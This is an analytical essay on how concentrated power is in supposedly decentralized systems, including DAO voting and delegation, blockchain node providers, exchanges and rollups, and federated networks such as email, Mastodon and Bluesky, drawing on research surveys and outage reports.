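Delegation is supposed to help people who don't have time to follow every proposal. Aave's members had created 743 proposals by June 2025, and *Monitoring Limits in DAO Governance* (2026) found that the number of proposals across DAOs has risen sharply while voting has stayed substantially concentrated.

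Pahari and colleagues compared the voting power of the ten largest accounts with and without delegation. Delegation raised their share by more than five percentage points in a fifth of DAOs, and by 19.5 points at Gitcoin, which funds open-source software. In about 40% of the DAOs that allow delegation, the difference was negligible.

They attribute the concentration partly to a technical limit. Most DAOs let an account delegate all its votes to one recipient or none. 0x, a trading protocol, is the exception. It lets one wallet divide its votes among several delegates, and it was the only DAO where delegated votes were less concentrated than direct ones. One example is weak evidence, especially since holders have registered only about 5% of 0x's tokens. But splitting votes would also let an exchange such as Binance register once and then delegate to its customers in proportion to what they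 own.

The websites where people choose delegates probably also influence whom they choose. Messias and Ide note that Tally, a widely used one, lists delegates by voting power by default. In the MIT experiment, wallets were listed in random order, and a wallet's position affected whether students chose it. Listing the most powerful delegate first would give that delegate an additional advantage with every visitor.

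Still, holders delegate to someone else less often than the totals suggest. Of the 49,635 delegations in Messias and Ide's Uniswap data, 92% are from an account to itself, which is just how holders register. The Gini coefficient of supporters per Uniswap delegate is low, at 0.08, mostly because tens of thousands of accounts have exactly one supporter each, though Messias and Ide describe it as a sign of a broad base of support. Among delegates with more than one supporter, the coefficient is 0.71. In ENS, by contrast, only 29% of delegations are from an account to itself, and one delegate has 6,614 supporters.

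Fritsch and colleagues found the same contrast in 2022. Delegates backed by many token holders held about 60% of the votes at ENS but under 10% at Compound and Uniswap, where most voting power came from single large holders. Those holders would have dominated even without delegation.

### The people who carry out the vote

Counting votes shows who controls a DAO only if the votes are binding. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the same 48 DAOs, found that 24 vote on Snapshot, a separate website. Voting there is free, so more people take part, but the result does not take effect by itself. A group of trusted signers usually has to carry it out. At Balancer in 2023, any six of eleven signers could do so.

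The signers can block an approved proposal by not carrying it out. At Balancer, six signers were enough to block a decision this way, however many people had voted for it. Signers could also technically carry out something nobody voted for, though everyone would see it at once in the public record. A few DAOs instead let anyone certify a vote's result. Disputes go to a kind of court, but its judges are token holders in a different project.

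In the other 24 DAOs, code carries out the result, and some have given a trusted group a veto as a precaution. Five of the ten vote-buying attacks failed, each because someone used their authority to stop the proposal. Compound's voters approved a veto only after an attacker won a vote in July 2024. Pahari and colleagues list seven DAOs, including Uniswap, that still have easily bought votes, last-minute voting and no veto. A DAO can reduce this risk without putting anyone in charge, for example by extending the vote when a late surge changes the result, but only four of the 48 have a rule against last-minute surprises.

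### The comparison with shareholders

Turnout is much lower in DAO votes than in shareholder votes, though defenders of DAOs sometimes argue that shareholders don't vote much either. Fritsch and colleagues put participation at US companies at about 70% of shares. At Compound and Uniswap, under 15% of circulating tokens took part in the average vote, so 7.5% was enough to win. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) puts typical DAO participation at about 5%. Even similar turnout would not show that DAOs are decentralized, because public companies are not designed to spread power.

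A better defense is that large voters seldom use their power against small ones. Fritsch and colleagues classed the largest accounts, which together held 90% of the votes, as large and the rest as small. The two groups disagreed on only 6 of 84 Compound proposals and one Uniswap proposal. In that Uniswap vote, 50.5% of the large accounts' votes were in favor, compared with 34.5% of the small accounts' votes.

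This is reassuring about how large voters behaved, but it doesn't show that control was spread out. People have little reason to propose anything the largest accounts oppose, and small voters may copy prominent ones. At Compound, 89% of votes were in favor, which suggests that much of the decision was made before the vote. Effective control, as defined for the d/acc assumption, also includes control that nobody has used yet.

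Quadratic voting is meant to curb large holders by making an account's votes equal the square root of its tokens. *Concave is the New Linear* argues that large holders can defeat such rules by splitting their tokens among many accounts. Changes to mining rewards face the same problem. In voting, giving each person one vote avoids it, but only where somebody can tell people apart. *Unpacking How Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) Work in Practice* (2023) compared ten DAOs and found that the least concentrated was Proof of Humanity, which gives each person one vote.

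### Second thoughts about token voting

By 2026, some investors who had funded DAOs were losing faith in them. In June, Ali Yahya, a partner at the crypto arm of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that the industry had spent ten years relearning that "direct democracy is a bad idea", as Weiss (2026) reports in *Crypto's most controversial governance idea is making a comeback*. His firm has been among the most popular delegates at Compound, so it has had both direct experience of the system and considerable power in it. Other investors wanted to try DAOs again in a different form.

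Abracadabra, the lending project behind a dollar-linked token called Magic Internet Money, was wound down by a vote of its DAO in October 2026. This was the second attempt, and it came after the quorum had dropped from 3 billion tokens to 300 million. Harrison (2026), in *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol*, valued the new quorum at about $26,000. The project had once held more than $6 billion. A quorum is meant to stop a few people from deciding for everyone, but a DAO whose members have stopped voting can't reach a high one, even for a vote to shut down.

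Aave's members were considering a change in the other direction. A DAO can control a program's code through votes, but in most countries it cannot own a trademark or a web address. A company or person has to own them on its behalf, and token holders cannot overrule that owner by vote. The October 2026 proposal would create a foundation in the Cayman Islands, with no members of its own, to hold Aave's intellectual property. Later phases would put the trademarks, web domains and code under the DAO's control (Jones, 2026, *Aave proposes Cayman foundation for DAO intellectual property*).

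In November 2026, staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission said that token holders who vote on a network's affairs do not automatically control it, a view that fits the evidence fairly well. Daodu (2026) noted in *SEC Staff Says Token Holders Who Vote Don't Automatically Control a Network* that the prices of Uniswap's and Aave's tokens barely moved.

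## Exchanges, wallets and hosting: the services between users and the chain

Most people who own tokens never run a validator or vote in a DAO. They use an app or website that relies on a company's servers. Some of these companies only pass information between users and the blockchain, and a user can switch to a competitor within an hour. Others hold their customers' assets, so customers can leave only if the company lets them withdraw.

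### Marlinspike's vanishing NFT

"Web3" is the idea of a web in which blockchains replace large platforms such as Facebook. In *My first impressions of web3* (2022), Moxie Marlinspike, the cryptographer who created the messaging app Signal, expected it to produce platforms again because "People don't want to run their own servers, and never will." Early web enthusiasts thought everyone would run their own web and mail servers. Almost nobody wanted to, so companies did it for them and grew large. Companies can also add features faster than a community can agree on changes to a shared protocol.

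Blockchains have the same weakness, because participating fully in one requires a server. *Depermissioning Web3* (Wang and Van Cutsem, 2025) reports that an Ethereum node needs 2 terabytes of storage and a 25-megabit connection. A phone or browser therefore has to get blockchain data from somebody else's node. When Marlinspike wrote, almost all apps got this data from one of two companies, Infura or Alchemy, which rent out access to their nodes. Neither company signed the data and the apps didn't check it, so users had to trust one company to report what was on a ledger that thousands of computers maintained without trusting each other.

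Marlinspike showed what this can lead to by making an NFT, a token that stands for a particular item, usually a picture. Most NFTs contain only a web address for the picture, so whoever controls the server at that address can change it. His looked different on two marketplaces, OpenSea and Rarible, and turned into a poop emoji in the buyer's wallet. After a few days OpenSea removed it without explanation, and it vanished from every wallet on his device. The token was still on the blockchain, but MetaMask, a popular wallet, got its list of his NFTs from OpenSea. It got his balance from Infura and his past transactions from a company called Etherscan.

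Later that month OpenSea had an outage, and MetaMask's co-founder Dan Finlay told Vice that the wallet keeps its own copy of a user's NFTs and that users can add a missing one by typing in its address. This is consistent with Marlinspike's account, because OpenSea returns no data during an outage, whereas in his case it reported that he had no NFTs. But it means that OpenSea had hidden his token from potential viewers without taking it from him. OpenSea's *Why are my items and collections delisted?* makes the same distinction. Losing those viewers is still a serious loss for an owner who hopes to sell the picture.

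The investor Chris Dixon objected, in a reply reproduced in *First Impressions of web3* (2022), that supporters of web3 never promised to do without central services. He cares more about whether the benefits of a growing network go to everyone or to one company. That is a fair standard, but the NFT case falls short of it, because wallets relied on OpenSea's private list of tokens even though the list on the blockchain was public.

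### Whether the missing checks arrived

Buterin accepted most of Marlinspike's argument. Barrett (2022), in *Signal's Moxie Marlinspike blasts Web3*, quotes him calling it a "correct criticism of the current state of the ecosystem" that missed where the ecosystem was going. He said developers had built the centralized versions first because those were easier and money was short. CriptoNoticias reports that he put his hopes in light clients and saw Ethereum's move to staking as the only realistic way to get them. *Answering Moxie's web3 piece* quotes his claim that the advanced cryptography was "currently being implemented".

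A light client is a program that checks a node's answers without storing the blockchain. It works like this:

1. The light client downloads only the header of each block, a short summary. On Bitcoin a header is 80 bytes and a full block about a megabyte.
2. It checks that the header is genuine. On Ethereum, a changing committee of validators signs each new one.
3. It asks any node for, say, an account balance. The node sends the balance and a proof, which is a series of fingerprints linking that balance to a single fingerprint in the header.
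4. It recomputes the fingerprints. If the node has lied about the balance, they don't match.

The proof is small because each fingerprint covers twice as many accounts as the one before. In a simple version with about a million accounts (2²⁰), twenty fingerprints are enough.

Buterin was right that people could build this. Costa Hackspacher, Trautwein and colleagues ran a light client called Helios for six hours on a Raspberry Pi Zero 2W, a hobbyist's computer much weaker than a modern phone (*Quantifying Ethereum Energy Consumption via Network Mapping*, 2026). So weak hardware is no longer a good reason for a wallet to skip the checks.

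*Efficient Query Verification for Blockchain Superlight Clients Using SNARKs* (2025) still described MetaMask, a widely used wallet, as connecting to a single node and trusting its replies. It also cited a scam in which thieves tampered with that connection to deceive their victims. MetaMask lets users pick a different provider, but Wang and Van Cutsem note that most people keep the default, Infura. The MIT wallet experiment gives some reason to expect this. Consensys owns both MetaMask and Infura, so it has little commercial reason to send users elsewhere.

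A light client protects users from false answers, but a node can still refuse to answer and can still see which accounts a user asks about. Marlinspike complained about this loss of privacy too, because a provider can link all the accounts in one wallet. The best protection against refusal is a large choice of nodes, but Wang and Van Cutsem point out that Ethereum pays validators to check blocks and pays nobody to answer requests. They built a prototype in which users pay nodes a tiny amount per answer and a node that gives a false answer loses part of a deposit. It would let anyone sell access to a node, but users would have to lock up money before their first request, while the big providers offer millions of requests for free.

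### How many providers and hosts there are

Wang and Van Cutsem also examined 383 apps that contact node providers directly. Infura served 47.5% of them, Alchemy 31.1%, Binance 12.0%, Ankr 9.4% and Cloudflare 6.8%. Because some apps use several providers, Infura and Alchemy together served at most 79%, and at least a fifth of the apps used neither. That is a high concentration, though lower than Marlinspike's "almost all". However, the count gives obscure and popular apps the same weight, and it excludes apps that reach the chain through the user's wallet, even if the wallet uses Infura.

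Some users can switch providers more easily than others. A MetaMask user can change one setting, but someone using an app that has its own contract with Alchemy usually has to wait for the developer to switch.

Costa Hackspacher and colleagues contacted Ethereum's nodes in June 2026 and identified the companies hosting them. Hetzner, which removed Solana's validators in 2022, was the largest identified host, with 1,149 of 6,934 nodes (16.6%). Amazon Web Services (AWS) hosted another 12.2%, bringing the two companies' share to just under 29%. This share isn't directly comparable to the one-third of stake needed to stop blocks from becoming final, because one node can serve many validators. The survey also missed nodes on home networks that don't accept incoming connections, so it probably overstates the cloud's share. Running it from Germany may have favored Hetzner.

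### What the outages stopped

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault at AWS in Virginia lasted about fourteen and a half hours. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, two copies of an automated program interfered with each other and deleted the network address of a database that many other Amazon services depend on.

The AWS outage also disrupted crypto companies. Coinbase customers couldn't log in, trade or move money, and the brokerage Robinhood had problems too (Weiss, 2025, *Coinbase, Robinhood down as Amazon outage briefly cripples the internet*). The Defiant's *AWS Outage Takes Down Coinbase* quotes Infura reporting a "widespread outage". Some MetaMask users saw a balance of zero, which CryptoSlate's *Why did MetaMask show $0 on Ethereum when AWS went offline?* traces to Infura. The same article reports that daily transactions on Base, a chain Coinbase created,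 fell by about 8%. Bitcoin, Ethereum and Solana kept producing blocks, according to Parameter.

Supporters of blockchains can fairly say that the decentralized part kept working, but the outage was a weak test of it. Amazon reports that machines already running when the fault began stayed healthy, so a node on a rented Amazon server could have kept running normally. It would be a much harder test if nodes lost their machines, as Solana's validators did at Hetzner.

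The missing checks could have prevented the false zeros, but they would not have restored service. A wallet that demanded a proof would have had none for a zero balance and could have reported that it had no answer. It still could not have sent a payment through Infura, but its user could have switched to a working provider and sent it from there. Coinbase's customers could not switch providers, because only Coinbase could move their coins.

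A month later, on 18 November, a fault at Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web pages for much of the internet, made some crypto websites unreachable for several hours. The blockchains again kept running, and people whose usual site was down could still use their tokens if they held their own keys and knew another way to reach the blockchain, though most users probably don't do both.

After the October outage, Coinbase promised to review how it used Amazon's data centers. On 7 May 2026 it went down again, and customers could not trade, deposit or withdraw for nearly ten hours. Gergely Orosz, in *Reliability fail*, quotes Coinbase's explanation that the system matching buyers with sellers was "pinned to a single building". That system has five computers and needs three to agree, so it can keep running if two fail, but not if the whole building does. InfoQ (2026) describes this as a trade-off,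 since keeping the computers close together makes trading faster. Coinbase was down for another 50 minutes in July because of a mistake in its own network settings (The Block's *Coinbase says 'low-risk' config change behind 50-minute July 14 outage*).

### Where holders keep their coins

The failure of an exchange can do more lasting harm than an outage, because customers may never get all their money back. When the exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, Buterin said that blockchains and the lending and trading programs on them had worked "flawlessly" (Fortune, 2022). He was right, but that was little help to FTX's customers, because the blockchain recorded the coins under the company's keys and the customers had only a claim on the company.

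*Cryptoassets consumer research 2025 (Wave 6)*, part of a regular survey by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, reports that 74% of crypto owners store or have stored their cryptocurrency on the exchange where they bought it, up from 59% in 2021. Only 13% chose cold storage, which means keeping the keys on a device that is not connected to the internet. YouGov surveyed 979 owners from its online panel in August and September 2025, and they could choose more than one answer. The rise since 2021 is far too large to be sampling error, and it happened even though the exchange FTX collapsed during that period.

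When asked what mattered most in deciding where to store their coins, 47% of respondents said safety and security, 21% ease of access and 5% privacy. Another 12% had not considered the matter. Concern for safety can be a reason to leave coins with a company, because someone who loses a key loses the coins for good, while an exchange can reset a password. An exchange may be safer for a careless person with a small holding. But it is doubtful that most people who chose one for safety compared the risks, since 34% of those who had used an exchange didn't know where their latest one was registered, and another 25% couldn't remember.

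They also tend to use the same few exchanges. Among 1,044 people who had bought crypto on an exchange, 61% had used Coinbase and 44% Binance. When choosing an exchange, half looked for ease of use and a quarter for a name they recognized, which favors companies that are already large. These figures measure how many people have used each exchange, not how much they trade or store there.

The survey covers one country, relies on self-reports, and counts each holder once, regardless of how much crypto they own. Exchanges' share of coins may be much smaller than their share of holders, and their share of governance tokens is fairly small. Owners of more than £1,000 of crypto were also more likely to put safety first (57%, compared with 40% of those with less), so they may be more willing to keep their own keys. The share of holders is probably the more relevant figure for d/acc, which aims to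 protect ordinary people and not only the wealthy or technically skilled.

### Tokens that somebody else can freeze

Taking coins off an exchange doesn't always end a company's control over them. A stablecoin is a token that its issuer promises to redeem for ordinary money, usually one dollar. The two largest are Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC. Both issuers can block an address, and then even someone with the keys can't move that issuer's stablecoins out of it. Circle froze the USDC in Tornado Cash this way. A holder worried about a freeze can easily switch to another token, but only before it happens.

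People also depend on companies for much of what they do with crypto besides speculation. In late 2023 Buterin wrote that people who save or pay with crypto "often do this through centralized means", giving exchange accounts and USDT as examples (Binance (2023)). Someone who keeps USDT in a private wallet would not count as an exchange user in the FCA's survey, but still depends on the company that issues the token.

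Rollups, which are cheaper chains that run on top of Ethereum, raise a similar problem. Users deposit tokens in a contract on Ethereum and trade them on the rollup. An operator called a sequencer puts the transactions in order, and a proof system determines which withdrawals the contract pays. In many rollups a small group, often called a security council, has the power to replace the contract's code in case something goes wrong. If nothing limits that power, the group can take the deposits.

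L2BEAT, which monitors rollups, sorts them into stages by how far this power extends, from Stage 0, where a few parties have full control, to Stage 2, where code does. According to L2BEAT's *Stages update*, at least 75% of a Stage 1 council must agree before it can overrule the proof system. In a council of eight, that takes six members, so any three can block it. At Stage 2, users get at least 30 days to leave before an unwanted change takes effect, and the council may step in only for errors that can be proved on the blockchain. The stages measure who is in control, not whether the code is safe. A Stage 2 rollup with a serious bug could lose everything with nobody able to step in quickly, which is the main argument for keeping a council.

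Few rollups have got far towards decentralization. L2BEAT tightened its definitions in June 2025, and Bankless reported that only 26 of 136 listed projects still qualified as rollups or similar chains. Eight of those 26 had reached Stage 1. *Only 2 Out of 50+ L2s Hit Stage 2 Decentralization*, which uses a broader count, found two at Stage 2 in early 2026. It quotes Buterin as admitting that progress had been "far slower and more difficult than originally expected". Chains built on top of another chain are generally called layer 2s. In 2023 Buterin had warned that some projects that call themselves a layer 2 are really "a highly centralized system secured by a multisig", meaning that a handful of people hold the keys (The Block's *Vitalik Buterin says original Web3 visions have 'faded into the background'* (2023)).

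Counting projects somewhat overstates the problem, because a tiny rollup counts as much as a large one. When growthepie rated 25 of these chains on its own scale in May 2026, the five in its "maturing" group included Arbitrum One and Base, two of the largest. Base alone held about $17 billion in October 2025. But *Ethereum Settlement Score (ESS)* argues that security councils keep some power even at Stage 2, and the stages reveal little about who runs a chain from day to day. In August 2025, Base stopped producing blocks for 33 minutes because a handover between its sequencers failed (The Block's *Base network says sequencer handoff failure caused 33-minute mainnet outage* (2025)). A Coinbase customer who moves coins from the exchange to a private wallet on Base controls the keys but still depends on a chain that Coinbase started.

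## Email, open social networks and other internet protocols

Companies became intermediaries between users and blockchains within about ten years. The same thing has happened with email, which is more than forty years old and has no tokens, block rewards or votes. Anyone can still run a mail server, but most people rely on a large company to handle their email.

### Who receives the mail

Every email address ends in a domain, such as example.org. The domain's owner publishes an MX record, a public entry that names the server that accepts mail for that domain. A sending server looks up the record, connects to the named server and delivers the message. The owner can name a server in their own office or one of Google's, and can change the record at any time.

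Researchers can therefore count who receives mail for each domain, but the names in the records are often misleading. The record for the University of California San Diego contains the university's name but leads to a machine belonging to Proofpoint, a company that filters mail. Liu, Akiwate and colleagues (2021), in *Who's Got Your Mail?*, also checked each server's security certificate and how the server identified itself. Their method missed 21 of 1,200 sampled domains. Reading the names alone gave the right answer for just 40% of a sample of .com domains with their own individual records.

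They followed 93,538 popular domains for four years. Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* is newer and covers about 659,000 domains, but it uses only the names.

| Where the domain's mail goes | Liu and colleagues, June 2017 | Liu and colleagues, June 2021 | Berezin, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 26.2% | 28.5% | 21.8% |
| Microsoft | 7.9% | 10.8% | 16.8% |
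| The domain's own server | 11.7% | 7.9% | 22.4% |

The figures in the last two columns differ because Berezin's method counts some outsourced mail as self-hosted and uses a different list of domains, not because self-hosting tripled after 2021. Within each series, self-hosting falls. Berezin's figure for 2016 was 44.6%, about twice his current one.

Email still looks fairly competitive when counted by domain. Berezin's shares give an HHI of roughly 0.08, about what a dozen equal-sized providers would produce. DNS Archive's *State of Email DNS 2026* (2026), which covers 30 million zones, attributes about three quarters of the market to companies other than Google and Microsoft. Many of those domains probably belong to small businesses whose web hosting came with email.

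However, counting domains is a poor way to measure control, because a bakery with two mailboxes counts as much as a bank with 50,000, and gmail.com counts only once. DNS Archive accepts that Google and Microsoft dominate business email, which it says has most of the mailboxes.

The two companies also see more mail than their share of mailboxes suggests, because every message has both a sender and a recipient. If each has a 38.6% chance of using Google or Microsoft, at least one of the two companies handles 62% of messages. If the chance is 60%, they handle 84%. In *The ecosystem is moving*, Marlinspike (writing as moxie0, 2016) complained that running his own server gained him little privacy, because Gmail seemed to be at the other end of every message.

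Customers of email filtering companies point their MX record at the filter, which removes spam and forwards the rest. According to Rao, Liu and colleagues (2024), 13% of the 1,000 most popular domains used one of just two such services. *They Will See Johnny's Message* (2026) infers that mail for zoom.us goes first to Proofpoint and then to Google. Counting by MX records would attribute that domain only to Proofpoint, and so understates how much mail ends up with Google.

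### Why small mail servers struggle

Organizations used to run their own mail servers. According to APNIC's *Who reads your email?* (2023), spam, abuse and growing traffic made servers so hard to run well that people preferred to pay somebody else to do it.

Mail servers treat mail as suspect when it comes from an IP address with no history of sending legitimate mail. Large email providers' addresses have that history, but a single family's server may never send enough mail to build one. Servers on home connections do even worse. *Serverless Electronic Mail* (2020) describes how internet service providers often give these connections changing addresses, which other mail servers also treat as suspect.

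Sean Kamath, who commented on Berezin's article, runs two mail servers for his family. Google usually marks his mail as spam, and he gets notices from Microsoft's Hotmail that he is on a block list. Berezin replied that this is almost always Microsoft's internal list, not a public one. Microsoft has a form for requesting removal, which sometimes works and sometimes gets no reply or a canned one.

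Small operators have little bargaining power. If Google rejects a family's server, the family loses contact with more than a fifth of the domains in Berezin's data, while Google's customers lose only a few potential correspondents. Nottingham's *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* describes this as a power imbalance that leaves the small operator with little recourse. Google can seriously harm a small operator without meaning to, because a filter that wrongly blocks one legitimate server in a thousand still works well for Google's customers.

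Large providers can also change what everyone else has to do. Domain owners can publish an SPF record, which lists the servers allowed to send mail in the domain's name, and a DMARC record, which specifies how receivers should handle mail that fails the checks. In 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to have a DMARC record, and Berezin sees a clear jump in adoption. By July 2026, 458,467 of the domains he tracks had one. Only 46.9% of those had a policy of quarantining or rejecting all failing mail. The most common record, identical on 58,064 domains, contains no request to act on such mail. So two companies brought about a change in settings across a large part of the internet without a new standard, but most domain owners did no more than the companies required.

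### How open chat, newsgroups and feeds lost ground

XMPP lets people on different chat servers message each other, roughly as the mail protocol does for email. Google's chat service, Talk, used it, so a Google user could chat with someone on jabber.org or on a private server. In May 2013 Google began replacing Talk with Hangouts, which did not exchange messages with other servers. EFF, a digital-rights group, pointed out that contacts on those servers would stop appearing as available, without notice to Google's users. Hangouts also took away the freedom to choose a provider, which Google had praised in Talk documentation that EFF quoted.

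Disruptive Telephony's *Did Google REALLY Kill Off All XMPP/Jabber Support In Google+ Hangouts?* (2013) quotes an interview in which Google's Nikhyl Singhal said the company had built Talk for business users and wanted something more social. He called dropping XMPP a difficult decision.

Google Talk's break with other XMPP servers was slower and less one-sided than people usually remember. *No, it's not the end of XMPP for Google Talk* (fippo, 2015) reported that Talk's old servers still exchanged messages with some others nearly two years later. But Google did not encrypt those connections, and since May 2014 a number of servers, including jabber.org, had refused unencrypted ones, which cut them off from the largest member of their network.

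Google could leave XMPP more easily than it could leave email. Many Talk users mostly chatted with other Google users, so they lost little when it left. If a mail provider stopped accepting outside messages, its customers would miss bills, tickets and messages from work. A federated network is therefore safest from this kind of withdrawal when even its largest member needs the others.

Usenet, a system of discussion groups, began in 1980. Its servers copied posts to one another, so junk posted on one server took up storage and annoyed readers on all of them. David Rosenthal, a computer scientist who worked on several early decentralized systems, mentions in a comment on *Decentralized Systems Aren't* (2024) that he gave up on Usenet when the groups he read had too much noise and too little worth reading. Internet companies gradually stopped running Usenet servers for their customers, and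 readers moved to web forums and social networks where someone was in charge of removing junk.

RSS never had much of a spam problem. A website lists its new articles in a file, called a feed, at a fixed address, and a program called a reader checks the feeds its user has chosen. Google ran the most popular reader and closed it in July 2013, soon after announcing Hangouts. Users could export their lists of feeds and continue elsewhere, and most blogs still publish feeds. But RSS lost its audience because social networks offered articles, conversation and recommendations in one place.

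### Why podcasts and websites stayed more open

Podcasts use RSS too. A show's feed lists the addresses of its audio files, and any app can read it, so publishers and listeners can choose their hosts and apps independently. Apple and Spotify still have influence because many listeners look for shows in their directories, and Spotify has paid for exclusive shows. But a show that disappears from one directory usually remains available in every other app.

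Podcasting has probably stayed open partly because listeners request what they want. Strangers can't add episodes to a subscriber's list, so podcasting doesn't need a powerful filter to screen them. Listeners also don't need their friends to use the same app, which keeps network effects weak. Publishers can include advertising in the audio file, so they can earn money without relying on the app. Blogs had most of the same strengths, which shows that these advantages are not enough once a rival format takes the audience.

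On the web, too, anyone can buy a domain, rent a server and publish a page that every browser can open, and can later move the site to another host without changing its address. Nottingham notes that many people expected the web to distribute power, and saw its potential for centralization only after large sites used network effects to dominate social networking and online marketplaces. Publishing is still open to anyone, but getting noticed is much less so because search engines and social networks direct readers to pages.

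### Mastodon's thousands of servers

Mastodon, released in 2016, is a federated alternative to Twitter. Volunteers, companies and clubs run separate servers, usually called instances, and users on one can follow users on another. Raman, Joglekar and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges in the Decentralised Web*, used checks made every five minutes on 4,328 instances between April 2017 and July 2018. The largest 5% had 90.6% of the users. (The paper's introduction gives a much lower figure, almost half the users on 10% of instances, which can't also be true of the same data.)

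The top 5% of the 4,328 instances still amounts to about 216 instances, too many for their operators to coordinate easily. As with the Gini coefficient, including many tiny instances makes the largest ones look more dominant than they are. The ten instances with the most posts had roughly 99,000 of the 239,000 users whose posts Raman and colleagues collected. Even together, those ten operators would not have hosted a majority of these users, although losing their servers could have removed 63% of posts.

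Hosting was much more concentrated than administration. The instances were spread over 351 networks, but three carried 62% of users. Amazon's network carried more than 30% of users with only 6% of the instances. Cloudflare also ranked among the leaders, but this probably overstates its role, since it often relays traffic for servers hosted elsewhere. Administrators had independently chosen the same cheap, well-known suppliers.

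Independence also made instances less reliable. The average instance was down 10.95% of the time, compared with 1.25% for Twitter in 2007, when Twitter was notorious for crashing. More than a fifth of instances disappeared permanently during the 15 months. On one day in July 2018, 105 went down together because their security certificates had expired. More than 85% of instances got their certificates from Let's Encrypt, a free service whose certificates last only 90 days.

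Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022 led many people to join Mastodon. *Flocking to Mastodon* (Zia, He and colleagues, 2023) traced 136,009 people who had advertised a Mastodon account on Twitter. They had joined 2,879 instances, and about 96% of them were on the largest quarter. Because that quarter still includes about 720 instances, it is more telling that mastodon.social, which Mastodon's own developers run, received more of these people than any other instance.

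Zia and colleagues found that about 4% of the newcomers had already switched instances. They typically left a big general instance for one about a subject such as history or artificial intelligence, and followed their friends. Of the people a switcher had followed on Twitter who also moved to Mastodon, an average of 47% joined the switcher's second instance at some point, compared with 11% for the first. So network effects can pull people away from the largest server as well as toward it, provided moving is easy. But the data cover only the first few weeks, when people were still getting used to Mastodon.

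The bigger obstacle was leaving Twitter. On average, only 6% of the accounts a migrant followed on Twitter had also moved. The typical migrant had 744 followers on Twitter and 38 on Mastodon, though the Mastodon accounts were only about five weeks old. *Straddling Two Platforms* (2025) found that sign-ups closely tracked the number of prominent tweets about Musk and Twitter, which suggests that many people were reacting to the news more than choosing a federated design. By spring 2024 Mastodon had 1.8 million monthly users, while Twitter claimed 528 million.

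### Bluesky, Nostr and IPFS

Bluesky's designers split up the jobs that a single Mastodon instance does. A personal data server stores a user's posts. A relay collects posts from all the servers, and an "AppView" turns them into timelines, replies and like counts. Each user has a permanent identifier in a central directory, which records where their data is stored. When a user changes hosts, the directory entry is updated and they keep their followers. *The Astrosky Ecosystem* (2026) argues that, if the company behind Bluesky turned hostile, users could move their data to new hosts and carry on using a copy of the app.

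So far, very few Bluesky users have moved to outside servers. Plurality, a blog that follows Bluesky's infrastructure, quotes the company's October 2025 statement that 99.99% of users were on its own infrastructure, although outsiders ran about 2,000 data servers. That makes the HHI of hosting practically 1. Even if the outside share were a hundred times larger, the HHI would still be 0.98. Are We Decentralized Yet?, a website that tracks both networks, rightly counts all the company's servers as one party.

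Abramov thinks counting servers is a habit from Mastodon that makes little sense for Bluesky. Mastodon users can only add more instances, he argues, while Bluesky's protocol lets people switch hosts or build a new app on the same posts, and running many full copies of the main database would achieve little. He is right that the two designs need different tests. A Bluesky user can leave a host without losing an audience, but this restrains the company only if somebody else can run the remaining parts of the system.

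Blacksky, a community-run project, has gone furthest in showing that this is possible. By January 2026 it had its own data server, moderation, app and a relay that handled hundreds of gigabytes a day. It was still building an AppView for the whole network, and only Bluesky's company ran one at the time. The company seems to want competitors, since one of its engineers had helped Blacksky. The company had also announced plans to hand the user directory to an independent Swiss association. Plurality describes the network as in transition, which seems accurate for the technology but seems to overstate how decentralized its use is.

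Whether these alternatives last may depend on money. Blacksky relies on crowdfunding, and Bluesky's audience is shrinking. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) counted 66.9 million identities in the directory, but many belong to people who no longer visit. Daring Fireball's *Bluesky's Active User Base Is Shrinking* (2026) quotes an estimate of 10.4 million monthly users of the mobile app in June 2026, down 27% in a year.

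The contrast with Mastodon is probably due in part to the sign-up page. Mastodon has long asked newcomers to think about which server to join, which confuses people but spreads them out. Bluesky puts them on the company's servers unless they choose otherwise. As in the MIT wallet experiment, most people take the first option they are shown, and the right to move has little effect on how users are distributed if nobody has a reason to use it.

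Nostr has no home servers. A user signs each post with a secret key and sends copies to several servers, called relays. If one relay closes or bans the user, the others still have the posts, and the user's identity doesn't depend on any of them. This replication solves the problem Mastodon users have when an instance vanishes. But relays store the same material many times, mostly without pay, and no single relay holds enough of the network's posts to recommend them well. If a user loses the key, no one can replace it.

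IPFS, a file-sharing network that many blockchain projects use for storage, identifies files by a fingerprint computed from their contents instead of by an address. Any computer that has the file can supply it, but somebody has to keep a copy online. Many people pay a company to do this, and many visitors reach the files through a company's website because their browsers don't support the protocol. Researchers who mapped the network in 2023 found that a high share of its nodes ran in commercial clouds. If Marlinspike's NFT had pointed to its picture by fingerprint instead of by web address, nobody could have swapped the picture, but it could still have disappeared.

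DSHR's Blog treats BitTorrent, an older file-sharing protocol, as the exception among such systems. It pays participants nothing, so large operators have no income to compete for, and it doesn't need participants to agree on a common record. Even so, most of the content is on a few large sites that list the files.

### Do open protocols stand still?

Marlinspike blames the failure of open networks on their inability to change. Users' expectations and attackers' methods keep changing, he argues, but a federated protocol improves only when thousands of independent operators and programmers adopt the same update. If one person's chat program lacks video, everyone who tries to video call that person is affected too. XMPP allowed extensions, but support for them was so uneven that nobody could be sure what would work. A company that controls every copy of its app can update them all, as WhatsApp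 did when it gave more than a billion people end-to-end encryption. In his view, Slack turned IRC, an older chat system, into a company-controlled service, and WhatsApp did the same with XMPP.

Moxie Marlinspike wrote in 2016 that his email was not end-to-end encrypted and probably never would be. Ten years later, ordinary email still isn't. The team behind Matrix, a federated chat network, conceded much of his argument in *on privacy versus freedom* (2020). Building the same features had taken them about six times as long as it had for their earlier centralized service. They also accepted that users gather on the most prominent server, which in their case was their own, with about 35% of the network's visible active users. But they reported that once a new feature was agreed, it went out as fast as on centralized services, and that the network had not split into incompatible versions. *signal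 you were the chosen one* (2022) cites Matrix, Mastodon's wider network and the web as proof that open systems can develop quickly.

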